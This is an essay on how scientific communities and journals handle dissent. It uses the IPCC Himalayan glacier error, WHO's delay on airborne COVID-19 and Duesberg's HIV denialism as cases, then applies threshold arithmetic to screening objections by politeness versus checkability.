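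Journals reject a lot of work that later attracts little interest. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* tracked manuscripts that ecology journals had turned down and found that they earned only 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journals that eventually published them. This comparison is better than most because both sets of papers appeared in the same journals. Other studies compare rejected papers with those the rejecting journal published, which benefited from its name. In *Outcome of Manuscripts Rejected From Intensive Care Medicine*, for example, 2.6% of the rejected papers that found another journal had more than five citations after a year, compared with 73% of the papers the journal accepted.

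Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* summarizes a 2015 study by Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero of 1,008 manuscripts sent to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and the *Lancet*. The journals accepted 62, and 757 of the rest were published elsewhere. The accepted papers had more citations on average, but the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, and editors had turned down 12 of those without sending them to reviewers.

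The journals rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, but this is only weak evidence that editors fear unusual work. The journals had accepted only 62 of the 819 papers that were eventually published, or about 8%. If they had chosen those 62 at random, they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. So the result gives no sign that the editors could spot the most influential papers, and little sign that they were hostile to them. The BMJ responded that its research editors don't try to predict citations, but look for work that could change clinical practice and interest a broad readership.

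Citations are also a poor test of whether reviewers treat dissent fairly. If most of a field rejects a view, papers that defend it will receive fewer citations, whether or not they are right. A low citation count may then reflect the same prejudice that led reviewers to reject the paper.

Studies of rejected manuscripts also can't count the manuscripts that nobody wrote. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a star's death, the star's collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars had controlled journals or grant panels when they died, so most of the newcomers had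 probably stayed away without anyone rejecting them. Some may have avoided an established leader, and others may have seen no point in competing on questions the leader had chosen.

### Data that would separate bias from judgment

Repeating the NeurIPS experiments, in which two committees reviewed the same papers, would not settle whether reviewers are biased against dissent. Chance leads to split decisions, but both committees could reject a paper either because they share a prejudice against it or because they correctly judge it to be bad.

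Clark and colleagues propose sending journals manuscripts with identical methods but different results, as Mahoney did, and want journals to consent to these audits. An audit would be more informative if the reviewers came from both sides of the dispute. If each side gave lower ratings to results that favored the other, prejudice would be the likely explanation. But if both sides doubted the same result, they might have good evidence against it.

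A more direct test would compare reviewers' decisions with whether the findings held up. Other teams would repeat studies from random samples of conventional and dissenting papers, all of which reviewers had scored just high enough to accept. If 60% of the conventional papers and 80% of the dissenting ones held up, reviewers must have demanded more from the dissenters. If 60% of both held up, reviewers were probably applying one standard, even if they had rejected far more of the dissenting papers. Repeating studies is expensive, and many theory and policy papers have no study to repeat.

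Both kinds of research would be easier if journals kept better records. Clark and colleagues knew of only one journal, *Meta-Psychology*, that shares its reviews of rejected manuscripts. They suggest letting rejected authors publish their reviews, which some who feel mistreated would do. The machine learning conference ICLR already makes its reviews public, so researchers can use them to estimate noise without running a second committee. In *The Review Lottery* (2026), a simulation based on ICLR reviews gave about the same rate of split decisions as the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

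Open reviews can't help with papers that never reach a reviewer. Nikolic argues in *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* that the decisions in which editors have the most freedom are also the hardest to check, and asks journals to record the basis for each one. An editor who rejects a paper at first reading may send only a form letter. Without a recorded reason, later researchers can't tell whether the editor saw a fatal flaw, expected the paper to bore readers, or disliked its conclusion.

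## Outsiders who were right and outsiders who were wrong

In a few disputes, later evidence has shown whether a community was right to reject an objection. Three of the best known concern the melting of the Himalayan glaciers, the airborne spread of COVID-19 and the cause of AIDS. The critics were right in the first two and wrong in the third. All of them had scientific training, and most were specialists in a neighboring field or in the same field but outside the group that controlled the claim. The critic who was wrong had the most impressive credentials.

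### The glaciers that were to vanish by 2035

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body, recruits researchers to assess the literature on climate change for governments. In the Asia chapter of its 2007 report, they wrote that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" was very high. In the next sentence, they predicted that the glaciers' area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometers by the same year. The two predictions contradict each other, and the glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometers.

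Bidisha Banerjee and George Collins, writing for Yale Climate Connections (2010), traced the passage to a 1999 article in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth*. The second prediction came from the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, whose prediction covered all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the date as 2350. The magazine had also divided one glacier's retreat by 21 years instead of 121, and the chapter's table contains the same mistake. The chapter cited a report by the conservation group WWF, which had calculated the rate correctly.

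Several reviewers questioned the passage before publication. David Saltz of Ben-Gurion University wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors admitted that they had missed this but did not change the text. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the glaciers of the western Himalayas were shrinking and supplied references, which the authors said they had been unable to obtain. They said they had made revisions in response to eight comments on the section, but in five of those cases the text didn't change.

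Fowler's comment met the norms of civility and constructiveness but accomplished nothing, while a much barer objection succeeded. The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, reports that the Indian government called a similar sentence in the draft summary for policymakers "a very drastic conclusion" that needed a reference or should be removed. The summary's writers removed it. They had good reason to listen to a government, since governments approve the summary line by line. The chapter's version, which no Indian official or expert had questioned, stayed in.

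Harold Shapiro, who chaired a later inquiry into the IPCC's procedures, told Science News that the cause was more likely negligence than bias (*Academies recommend that IPCC make changes*). Reviewers had sent some 90,000 comments on the whole draft report, and Shapiro guessed that the authors were overwhelmed. A warning outside the formal review also failed. The Austrian glaciologist Georg Kaser, an author of another volume of the same report, told AFP that he had told colleagues about the mistake in late 2006 (*In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast*, 2010). Murari Lal, a lead author of the chapter, said he never received the warning, according to a newspaper article quoted in Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010).

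The IPCC's chairman dismissed the next challenge rather than overlooking it. In November 2009, India's environment minister released *Himalayan Glaciers* (Raina 2009), a review by V. K. Raina, a retired deputy director general of the Geological Survey of India. It found that the glaciers were shrinking but not at an abnormal rate. Rajendra Pachauri, the chairman, called the minister's statement "extremely arrogant", compared such views to "school boy science" and remarked that Raina had "retired years ago" (Randeep Ramesh 2009, *India arrogant to deny global warming*). By January, according to Oneindia (2010), Pachauri had also called the report "voodoo science" because it lacked peer review, and Lal had "outright rejected" the idea that the IPCC was wrong.

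The lack of peer review was a real weakness in Raina's report, but the 2035 claim wasn't peer reviewed either. Raina also made mistakes. In *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (2010), a letter to *Science*, Cogley, Kaser and two other scientists rejected Raina's suggestion that the glaciers are responding to the climate of up to 15,000 years ago. They also calculated that for the glaciers to vanish by 2035, the ice would have to melt 25 times faster than it had between 1960 and 1999.

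*Science* published the letter online on January 20, 2010, the same day the IPCC (2010) acknowledged that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates". The correction came almost three years after the paragraph was published, but only about ten weeks after Raina's report drew public attention to the subject. Pachauri refused to apologize but conceded that the mistake had hurt the panel's credibility, according to Governance Now's *Pachauri won't apologise, admits IPCC's credibility damaged* (2010). Raina's milder assessment has not held up well either. India's Ministry of Earth Sciences estimates that between 1975 and 2023 the Indian Himalayan glaciers lost ice equal to a layer of water 26 meters deep.

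### An airborne virus

In March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne" and presented this as a correction of misinformation. Infection control specialists thought the virus traveled mainly in droplets that fall to the ground within a meter or two, so the WHO advised people to keep their distance and wash their hands. If the virus also floated in smaller particles, people would need ventilation and better masks as well.

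Scientists who study airborne particles thought the COVID-19 virus did float in the air. Some of them argued this to WHO advisers in a video meeting in early April but did not persuade them. In July they published an appeal in the journal *Clinical Infectious Diseases*, led by Lidia Morawska, an air quality specialist at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), and Donald Milton of the University of Maryland. QUT's *We ignore COVID-19 airborne spread indoors at our peril* (2020) reports 239 signatories from 32 countries, in fields from virology to building engineering.

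Morawska and Milton (2020), in *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019*, noted that researchers had found the virus's genetic material in tiny airborne droplets, and that the virus could stay infectious in droplets of that size. They argued by analogy that it probably spread as other respiratory viruses do. They claimed proof "beyond any reasonable doubt" only for an early step, that people release viruses in droplets small enough to stay in the air. A reasonable skeptic could still ask how many infections happened this way.

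The BMJ reported that some members of the WHO's infection control committee objected on grounds of cost, worrying that poorer countries would spend money on ventilation systems instead of treatment because of a threat that was not fully proved. Morawska replied that the first thing to do was to open windows. The members' worry was legitimate, but it was about how to respond to airborne spread, not whether it happened.

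Three days after the appeal appeared, the WHO accepted that airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms could not be ruled out. In the spring of 2021 it described such spread as a normal route of infection, and in December 2021 it first used the word "airborne" on its public information page. The correction took about 17 months from the appeal, with little public acknowledgment that the earlier statement had been wrong. In 2022 Soumya Swaminathan, then leaving her post as the WHO's chief scientist, said that the organization should have acted much earlier. Nobody has a good estimate of how many infections an earlier change would have prevented, because many governments and employers would have ignored the advice or could not have followed it.

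*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission during the COVID-19 pandemic?*, by Jose-Luis Jimenez and colleagues (2022), traces the resistance back to Charles Chapin, an American public health official. In 1910 Chapin argued that nearly all infections spread by contact or at close range, partly to rid medicine of the old belief that disease came from bad air. Later specialists took the fact that people mostly infect those near them as proof that droplets were responsible. But floating particles are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, as smoke is near a smoker, so airborne spread could produce the same pattern. According to Jimenez and colleagues, specialists accepted droplet spread without direct proof but demanded strong proof of airborne spread.

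*Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2021) draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu to argue that a small group of infection control experts controlled the WHO's advice and shared a view of good evidence that favored clinical trials over physics and engineering. An aerosol scientist could therefore present excellent evidence that the committee didn't count as evidence. Both studies come from one side of the dispute, since Morawska and Greenhalgh helped write the first. But the double standard they describe is easy to check, because nobody had run a trial to show that droplets carried the virus.

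### Peter Duesberg and HIV

Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, was an expert on retroviruses, the virus family that includes HIV, and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences. In a 1987 article in *Cancer Research*, he argued that HIV was harmless. He later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on AZT, the first drug against the virus.

Part of the 1987 argument rested on a real puzzle. Researchers could find HIV in only a tiny fraction of the blood cells that AIDS destroys, and they could not explain how so little virus did so much damage. Over the next eight years, they solved the puzzle by finding far more virus in the lymph nodes and showing that the body was making and clearing enormous numbers of virus particles every day.

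Duesberg got a much better hearing than most dissenters. *Science* printed a debate between Duesberg and three leading AIDS researchers in 1988, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a long statement of the argument in 1989, and *Science* ran a lengthy investigation of the claims in 1994. But in 1993 John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, refused Duesberg an automatic right of reply. Maddox complained that Duesberg treated every unanswered question as proof against HIV and dismissed evidence against the drug theory. This is close to Helen Longino's view that critics can lose equal standing by failing to respond to criticism.

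People with hemophilia regularly received clotting factor made from donated blood, and Duesberg thought that impurities in it, not HIV, had made them ill. British patients allowed a good test of this, because some had caught HIV from the clotting factor and others had not. *Mortality before and after HIV infection in the complete UK population of haemophiliacs* (Darby et al., 1995) compared the two groups. Among patients with severe hemophilia, the yearly death rate stayed at 8 per 1,000 in those without HIV but had reached 81 per 1,000 by 1991–92 in those with it. From 1996, combinations of antiviral drugs sharply cut deaths from AIDS, which should not have happened if HIV was harmless and antiviral drugs caused AIDS.

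By 2000 scientists called Duesberg's position "denialism". But that year Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, invited Duesberg and other doubters to join an advisory panel on AIDS, along with mainstream scientists. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a declaration the same year that HIV causes AIDS. Mbeki's government kept resisting drug treatment and began a national program only in 2004, after losing a court case over drugs that help prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies.

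*Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (2008) compared the number of people who received the drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number the country could reasonably have treated. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated that more than 330,000 people died and 35,000 babies were born with HIV because of the delay. Nicoli Nattrass, an economist in Cape Town, used one province's faster program as the comparison and estimated 343,000 avoidable deaths between 1999 and 2007. Both estimates depend on a judgment about what was feasible. They count the deaths caused by the government's policy, and Duesberg was only one influence on that policy. Mbeki also distrusted the drug companies and worried about the drugs' side effects and price.

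Duesberg could still publish his views. In 2009 the journal *Medical Hypotheses*, which did not use peer review, accepted a paper by him and coauthors that disputed the estimate of deaths. The publisher withdrew it after protests, and another journal printed a revised version in 2011.

### Why remembered dissenters mislead

The glacier and virus cases can mislead, because scientists like to tell stories about critics who turned out to be right. Delborne (2016), in *Suppression and dissent in science*, notes that the scientific community celebrates dissenters such as Galileo once it has recognized that they were correct. Textbook authors have a reason to include Galileo because readers still need the theory, but little reason to include a critic who was wrong and had to be refuted only once. People do remember Duesberg, who was wrong, but mainly because so many South Africans died.

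People remember the IPCC case selectively. They retell the comments by Saltz and Fowler, two out of some 90,000. Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on* reports that after critics had scanned the 938-page volume for errors, the glacier claim was still the only substantial mistake they had found. The IPCC's authors must therefore have been right to reject most of the comments they turned down on matters of substance, and no journalist wrote about those. People have also mostly forgotten that Raina's report contained a serious mistake.

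People who tell these stories also exaggerate how badly the vindicated critics were treated. In the 1980s, the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers. Marshall swallowed some to make the point, and the two won a Nobel Prize in 2005. In *Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?* (2004), the physician Kimball Atwood disputed the popular story that a hostile profession ignored them for years. *The Lancet* had published their main paper in 1984, and researchers around the world soon began testing the idea. A US expert panel recommended antibiotics for ulcers in 1994, and ten years is about how long it takes to run clinical trials and get convincing results.

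As in psychology's dispute over tone, a few famous cases can't show how often dissenters are right.

### Polanyi's defense of the people who rejected his theory

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who later became a philosopher, had good reason to complain about scientific orthodoxy. In 1914–16 he proposed a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, which required the surface to attract gas molecules through several layers. Most scientists thought that all such forces were electrical and that the first layer would block them. Irving Langmuir's rival theory, in which the gas forms a single layer, won general acceptance. When Polanyi presented his own theory in Berlin, Albert Einstein and Fritz Haber objected that it disregarded what physicists knew about the structure of matter.

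In 1930 the physicist Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain a kind of attraction that intervening molecules do not block. This removed the main objection to Polanyi's theory of adsorption, but chemists went on neglecting it for years. Polanyi told the story in a 1963 *Science* paper, *The Potential Theory of Adsorption*, and defended the chemists who had rejected the theory. Polanyi argued that scientists can't work together without a shared view of how nature behaves, and that they have to presume evidence against that view is mistaken, even when they can't say what is wrong with it. Otherwise they would spend all their time on false alarms. This rule would sometimes lead a community to reject a correct theory, but Polanyi thought it was worth following anyway.

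This is a good defense of how scientists treated Duesberg. They presumed he was wrong, but they still let his argument be published and collected the evidence that settled the question.

Polanyi's presumption in favor of the view most specialists hold does not excuse the IPCC, because glaciologists did not believe that the Himalayas would lose their ice by 2035. Kaser said the figure was too wrong to be worth discussing. The report's claim was the unorthodox one, and the chapter's writing team defended it because it was their own.

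The WHO's advisers could appeal to Polanyi with more justification, since droplet spread was the standard view in infection control. But Polanyi's mistreated theory concerned gases on surfaces, and the delay in accepting it harmed hardly anyone but him. During a pandemic, people who follow the wrong advice can die while specialists wait for better evidence. Polanyi's presumption is a guide to what scientists should believe for the time being, but it doesn't justify a health agency in announcing that belief as fact, or in withholding easy advice such as opening windows until the belief changes.

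### Which dissent can a community discount?

Philosophers have tried to define when dissent does so much harm and so little good that experts need not engage with it. In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner (2015) wrote about campaigns against climate science, which take up researchers' time and make them afraid to state their conclusions. They proposed four conditions that together are enough to make dissent harmful to knowledge. Two of the conditions distinguish producer risks, the costs to a business if regulators wrongly judge its product dangerous, from public risks, the costs to everyone else if regulators wrongly judge it safe.

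| Condition | Raina on glaciers | Aerosol scientists on COVID-19 | Duesberg on HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would probably do severe harm | Yes, if governments failed to prepare for water shortages | Possibly, if countries diverted money from treatment | Yes, if patients went untreated |
| The dissenting research breaks the field's established standards | Arguably, with no peer review and few citations | No | Not clearly in 1987, but yes by the mid-1990s |
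| The dissenters avoid producer risks at the expense of public risks | Arguably | No, the reverse | No, since Duesberg warned of harm from a company's drug |
| The two kinds of risk fall on different people | Yes, on polluters and on farmers downstream | Partly | Partly, on drug makers and on patients |

The conditions give the right answer for the aerosol scientists but a worrying one for Raina, who wrote that nobody could attribute the movement of a glacier's tip to the climate without "many centuries of observations". A government that needed that much proof could never act on climate change, so a strict reader could conclude that Raina's report met all four conditions. Yet Raina was right that the glaciers were not about to disappear. The conditions apply to a whole body of work, which can be bad overall and still contain a valid objection.

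Although Duesberg's dissent did the most damage, it doesn't meet Biddle and Leuschner's third condition for harmful dissent. They had in mind industries that profit from doubt, and Duesberg had no industry behind him. This doesn't refute them, because they offer their conditions as sufficient, not necessary. But a community can't conclude that dissent is harmless just because it doesn't meet them all.

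Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, has stressed bad faith. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), she and Erik Conway described how a few physicists with ties to industry disputed the dangers of tobacco smoke, acid rain, ozone depletion and global warming in turn. On their account, the physicists aimed to delay regulation rather than find the truth. Much of the evidence came from internal tobacco company documents that lawsuits had made public, often decades after the companies wrote them.

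Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), reply that bad faith is a poor guide because outsiders can seldom establish someone's motives. Industry money doesn't prove dishonesty, and people with bad motives sometimes make good arguments. The three cases support this view. Pachauri questioned the Indian minister's motives, and the minister did have some political ones, since a climate summit was a month away, but the IPCC's date was still wrong. Duesberg seems to have been sincere, and kept up his argument although it wrecked his reputation and cost him research funding, so a community that discounted only insincere critics would have had to keep listening to him.

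Oreskes's partial answer is that we don't need to know what people are thinking to notice that the same few deny one well-established danger after another. That pattern takes years to emerge, though, and it can show only that a source is unreliable, not that a given objection is wrong.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann doubt that any criterion can reliably pick out harmful dissent. Boaz Miller (2021) disagrees in *When Is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* Miller asks whether the dissent came from an illegitimate political process, whether it distributes the risks of error unjustly, and whether the dissenters demand an amount of evidence outside the range scientists accept. The last criterion is the most useful here. By the mid-1990s Duesberg was demanding more evidence about HIV than doctors require for any other virus. Raina's demand for many centuries of observations also falls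 far outside the normal range, whereas the argument that the glaciers would not vanish by 2035 needed only arithmetic.

It is hard to know whose range counts. Infection control specialists and aerosol physicists had different ideas of sufficient evidence, so each group could say that the other was outside the accepted range. Sokal (2026) raises the same problem in *Academic Freedom, No-Platforming, and Appeals to "Disciplinary Competence"* when discussing which speakers universities may turn away. Sokal argues that institutions should ask which standards are good at finding the truth before asking which field has the authority. Sokal also warns that defenders of orthodoxy can easily accuse dissidents of lacking "impartial reasoning" or breaching "professional standards", because people apply such terms so subjectively. But someone still has to judge which standards are good, and in 2020 the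 WHO's committee would have chosen its own standards.

The sociologist Brian Martin proposed a simpler check, which is to see whether a community treats a dissenter differently from other scientists with similar records. Delborne describes this as the double standard test, and it sorts the three cases better than any of the philosophers' criteria. Pachauri dismissed Raina's report for lacking peer review while defending a claim that came from a magazine. The WHO's advisers wanted stronger evidence for airborne spread than for droplet spread. Duesberg, if anything, got more space in leading journals than an ordinary scientist with the same evidence would have.

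However, the test is about how the community behaves, and people who are wrong also get treated unfairly. Delborne gives the example of paranormal research, whose supporters faced double standards when they tried to publish. Delborne adds that asking for stronger evidence may be rational when a claim would upset much accepted knowledge.

The theory that AIDS came from a polio vaccine is a clearer warning. Some dissenters argued that the vaccine, given to about a million Africans between 1957 and 1960, had carried a monkey virus into humans. Martin found that scientists asked for far more evidence for this theory than for the orthodox one and had not bothered to test the surviving vaccine. Laboratories tested it in 2000 and found no trace of the virus. A few years later, Michael Worobey and colleagues showed that the virus in chimpanzees near the place where the vaccine was supposedly contaminated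 belonged to a different lineage from the one behind the epidemic. The dissenters had a fair complaint about how scientists had treated them, but their theory was false.

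## Screening objections: base rates, costs and cues

People eventually learned who was right in the disputes over glaciers, COVID-19 and AIDS, but an editor has to decide which objections to read before anyone knows. Doctors face a similar problem when they are unsure of a diagnosis and must decide whether to treat the patient. The arithmetic they use also works for objections, and it can be used to work out when screening them for politeness saves or wastes time.

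### Hit rates and likelihood ratios

Suppose an expert community receives 2,000 objections a year, of which 100 are valid. The base rate, which is the share of all objections that are valid, is then 5%. A moderator applies a civility screen that rejects whatever sounds rude, and it lets through 60% of the valid objections and 40% of the invalid ones. The 60% is the screen's hit rate, and the 40 valid objections it rejects are false rejections. These figures are invented, but the same quantities exist for any real screen.

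The likelihood ratio measures how much a cue such as politeness reveals about an objection's validity. It is the probability of finding the cue in a valid objection divided by the probability of finding it in an invalid one. Here the ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, for politeness and 40/60, or about 0.67, for rudeness. A cue with a ratio of 1 would be uninformative. *Likelihood ratios*, an article for clinicians, explains that the ratio does not depend on how common a disease is. Similarly, a forum could measure the ratio for politeness and keep using it after an influx of bad objections lowered the base rate, as long as valid and invalid objections were each polite as often as before.

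A moderator can update the chance that an objection is valid by multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio. A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. For a polite objection the odds become 1.5 to 19, a probability of 7.3%. For a rude one they become 0.67 to 19, or 3.4%. The moderator therefore learns only a little from the tone.

### When an objection is worth reading

Let c be the cost of reading an objection properly, V the value of catching an error, and p the chance that the objection is valid. Reading it gains pV − c on average, so it deserves a reading when

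p > c / V.

If reading an objection takes 5 hours and catching an error saves other researchers 200 hours of misdirected work, reading is worth the time when the chance of catching an error exceeds 5/200, or 2.5%. Rude objections, at 3.4%, exceed this threshold.

This is a special case of a rule that the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) states the rule as treating a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For objections, B is V − c, because even a useful objection takes time to read, and H is c, so the formula reduces to c/V.

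The threshold depends on what is at stake. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that doctors should treat a severely ill patient on weaker evidence, because withholding treatment could do that patient more harm. Likewise, if an error in a drug dose or a safety test would waste 2,000 hours or do equivalent harm, an objection to it is worth reading if it has a 0.25% chance of being right.

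Most editors could not say how many hours a caught error is worth. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, avoid this problem by starting from the probability p and calculating how much worse one mistake would have to be than the other to justify acting. This critical ratio is (1 − p)/p. For the rude objections it is 28.5, so an editor should read them if missing a valid objection is at least 28.5 times as bad as wasting time on an invalid one. In the example it is 39 times as bad, so the editor should read them. An editor can often judge whether one mistake is that much worse than the other without valuing either in hours.

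### Politeness against checkability

Unlike the civility screen, a second screen ignores tone and admits any objection that makes a claim readers can check, such as one that points to a miscalculated figure or includes a script that makes a model recite its test questions. Suppose that 85% of valid objections and 10% of invalid ones pass this screen.

| | Read everything | Civility screen | Checkability screen |
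|---|---|---|---|
| Objections read | 2,000 | 820 | 275 |
| Valid objections found | 100 | 60 | 85 |
| Share valid among those read | 5% | 7.3% | 30.9% |
| Share valid among those rejected | – | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Hours spent reading | 10,000 | 4,100 | 1,375 |
| Net hours saved | 10,000 | 7,900 | 15,625 |

The civility screen does worse than no screen. It rejects 1,180 objections, 40 of them valid, and finding those 40 would have been worth the time spent reading all 1,180. The checkability screen also rejects some valid objections, but they are so rare among its 1,725 rejections that finding them would not be worth the reading time.

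A community that requires objections to be both polite and checkable loses most of the advantage. If politeness and checkability are unrelated, 51 valid and 76 invalid objections pass both screens, and the net saving falls from 15,625 hours to 9,565. Of the checkable objections that the community rejects for rudeness, 23% are valid. Once a better cue is available, tone adds very little information, and screening on it greatly reduces the time saved.

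The civility screen is still useful when reading time is short. Reading every objection takes 10,000 hours, or about five people working full time for a year, and few forums have that. If the community has only 4,100 hours, reading the 820 polite objections saves 7,900 hours, while reading 820 at random saves 4,100. Readers who are short of time and have no better cue are right to start with the polite objections, though the rest are not worthless.

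The base rate matters even more. With these likelihood ratios and time estimates, the civility screen is the best of the simple policies only if between about 1.7% and 3.7% of objections are valid. Above that range the community should read everything, and below it polite objections aren't worth reading either. The checkability screen is useful from about 0.3% to 13%. In a forum where noise has driven the base rate down to 1%, reading everything wastes 6,000 hours and the civility screen wastes 1,620, while the checkability screen still saves 2,325. Moderators of crowded forums and editors of quiet journals can therefore be right to screen objections differently.

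The calculation for the checkability screen assumes that every caught error is worth the same, but errors that are easy to check may be the small ones. A wrongly rounded p-value takes a minute to confirm, while the aerosol scientists' argument that a whole profession had misread the evidence on droplets could not be settled quickly. If the 15 valid objections that fail the screen were worth 600 hours each, it would be worth reading all 1,725 rejected objections. A checkable objection can also be wrong, as Peter Duesberg's claim about patients with hemophilia was, but checking it exposes the error.

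### What the civility screen does to outsiders

Suppose that outsiders sent 30 of the 100 valid objections and that only 40% of those 30 sound civil by local standards. An outsider may not know that members of this community open with praise, or that "this is wrong" counts as an insult there. The civility screen then rejects 18 of the outsiders' valid objections, or 60%. It rejects 40 valid objections in all, so the other 22 come from the insiders' 70, or 31%. Although the moderator applies the same rule to everyone and ignores credentials, a valid objection from an outsider is nearly twice as likely to be rejected as one from an insider.

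A community that screens by standing and ignores all outsiders saves time only if they send enough objections. If they sent 1,000 of the 2,000, then 3% of their objections are valid, which is above the 2.5% threshold, and ignoring them loses the community a net 1,000 hours. If they sent more than 1,200, the share falls below 2.5%, and ignoring them all saves time compared with reading them all. Even then, a ban is cruder than the checkability screen. Applied to 1,000 outsiders' objections at the same pass rates, that screen would raise the share of valid ones from 3% to about 21%.

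In these calculations, an error caught by an outsider counts the same as one caught by an insider. If Helen Longino is right that insiders rarely notice the assumptions they share, an outsider's valid objection may be worth more, because no insider would have raised it later.

### Reading a random sample of the rejected objections

A community normally learns the truth only about objections it reads, so its screen can lose valid objections for years without anyone noticing. Random checks of the rejected pile are the simplest remedy. In the example, the community could run them as follows:

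1. Keep every rejected objection, with the reason for rejection and whether the critic was an outsider.
2. Draw 200 of the 1,180 at random.
3. Mix them with accepted objections and give each a full reading by someone who doesn't know which pile it came from and didn't write the criticized work.
4. Multiply the share found valid by the size of the pile.

Step 3 matters because a reader who knows that a moderator has already rejected an objection may judge it unevenly, just as Michael Mahoney's reviewers found more faults in a manuscript when they disliked its results.

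If the readers find 7 valid objections in a sample of 200 rejections, or 3.5%, the community can estimate that its screen rejected about 41 valid objections in total. It found 60 by the usual route, so the screen's estimated hit rate is 60/101, or 59%. The check takes 1,000 hours and catches errors worth 1,400 hours, so it is worth doing for those errors alone. With a good screen, the check would take more time than the errors it catches are worth. A sample of 200 from the checkability screen's rejections would turn up about two valid objections, worth about 400 hours, and the other 600 hours or so would go to confirming that the screen works.

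Seven out of 200 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1.5% to 7%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the share is above or below the 2.5% threshold. Several years of checks would narrow the range. Finding out whether outsiders fare worse would also take a separate, larger sample of their objections, because few of them are valid.

Random checks can also give screeners a reason to judge objections honestly. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of ways to reward truthful answers, notes that scoring people against the truth gives them a reason to be accurate even when the truth will probably never be known, as long as there is some chance that it will. A moderator could record the probability that each rejected objection is valid, knowing that a few of these objections will be chosen at random for a full reading and used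 to score the moderator's estimates.

Random checks of rejected objections can't recover the ones that nobody sent. A community whose hostility or demand for remedies keeps critics quiet could find that it had wrongly rejected nothing and still be missing valid objections.

### The surprisingly popular answer

A community may reject a valid objection even after reading it in full, because most members don't understand it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to find a correct answer that only a minority holds. Each person gives an answer and predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it lost the vote.

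Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people in their study said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. The capital is Harrisburg, and those who knew this also knew the mistake was common, so they expected to be outnumbered. "No" therefore got more votes than people had predicted.

Suppose 100 specialists vote on whether a subtle criticism of a proof is valid, and they start out thinking it equally likely to be valid or invalid. If it is valid, 40% of them will see why, and if it isn't, 10% will wrongly accept it. The specialists know these rates. In both cases, the majority will call the criticism invalid.

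A specialist who finds the criticism convincing now gives it a 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80% chance of being valid, and so predicts that 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% of colleagues will find it convincing too. By the same reasoning, an unconvinced specialist gives it a 40% chance of being valid and predicts that 22% of colleagues will find it convincing.

| | If the objection is valid | If it is invalid |
|---|---|---|
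| Actual votes for "valid" | 40% | 10% |
| Average predicted votes for "valid" | 26.8% | 23.2% |
| Majority verdict | Invalid | Invalid |
| Surprisingly popular verdict | Valid | Invalid |

The method works here because people who are unsure which case they are in predict a vote between 10% and 40%, while the actual vote is either 10% or 40%. A rule that 40% of the votes is enough would give the same verdicts, but only someone who already knew these rates could choose that threshold.

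Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions with known answers and found that it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 14% on general knowledge and by 48% on state capitals, but each state capital question named the state's largest city, which invites people to mistake that city for the capital, as with Philadelphia.

The art questions are closer to expert judgment. Twenty professionals, mostly gallery managers, guessed the prices of modern artworks. They knew that expensive works are rare, so each leaned toward a low price. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Majority voting counted this shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method in effect accepted a high price when about 25% of the votes favored it. Readers of an astonishing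 objection may make the same kind of mistake, since each knows that most such objections are wrong.

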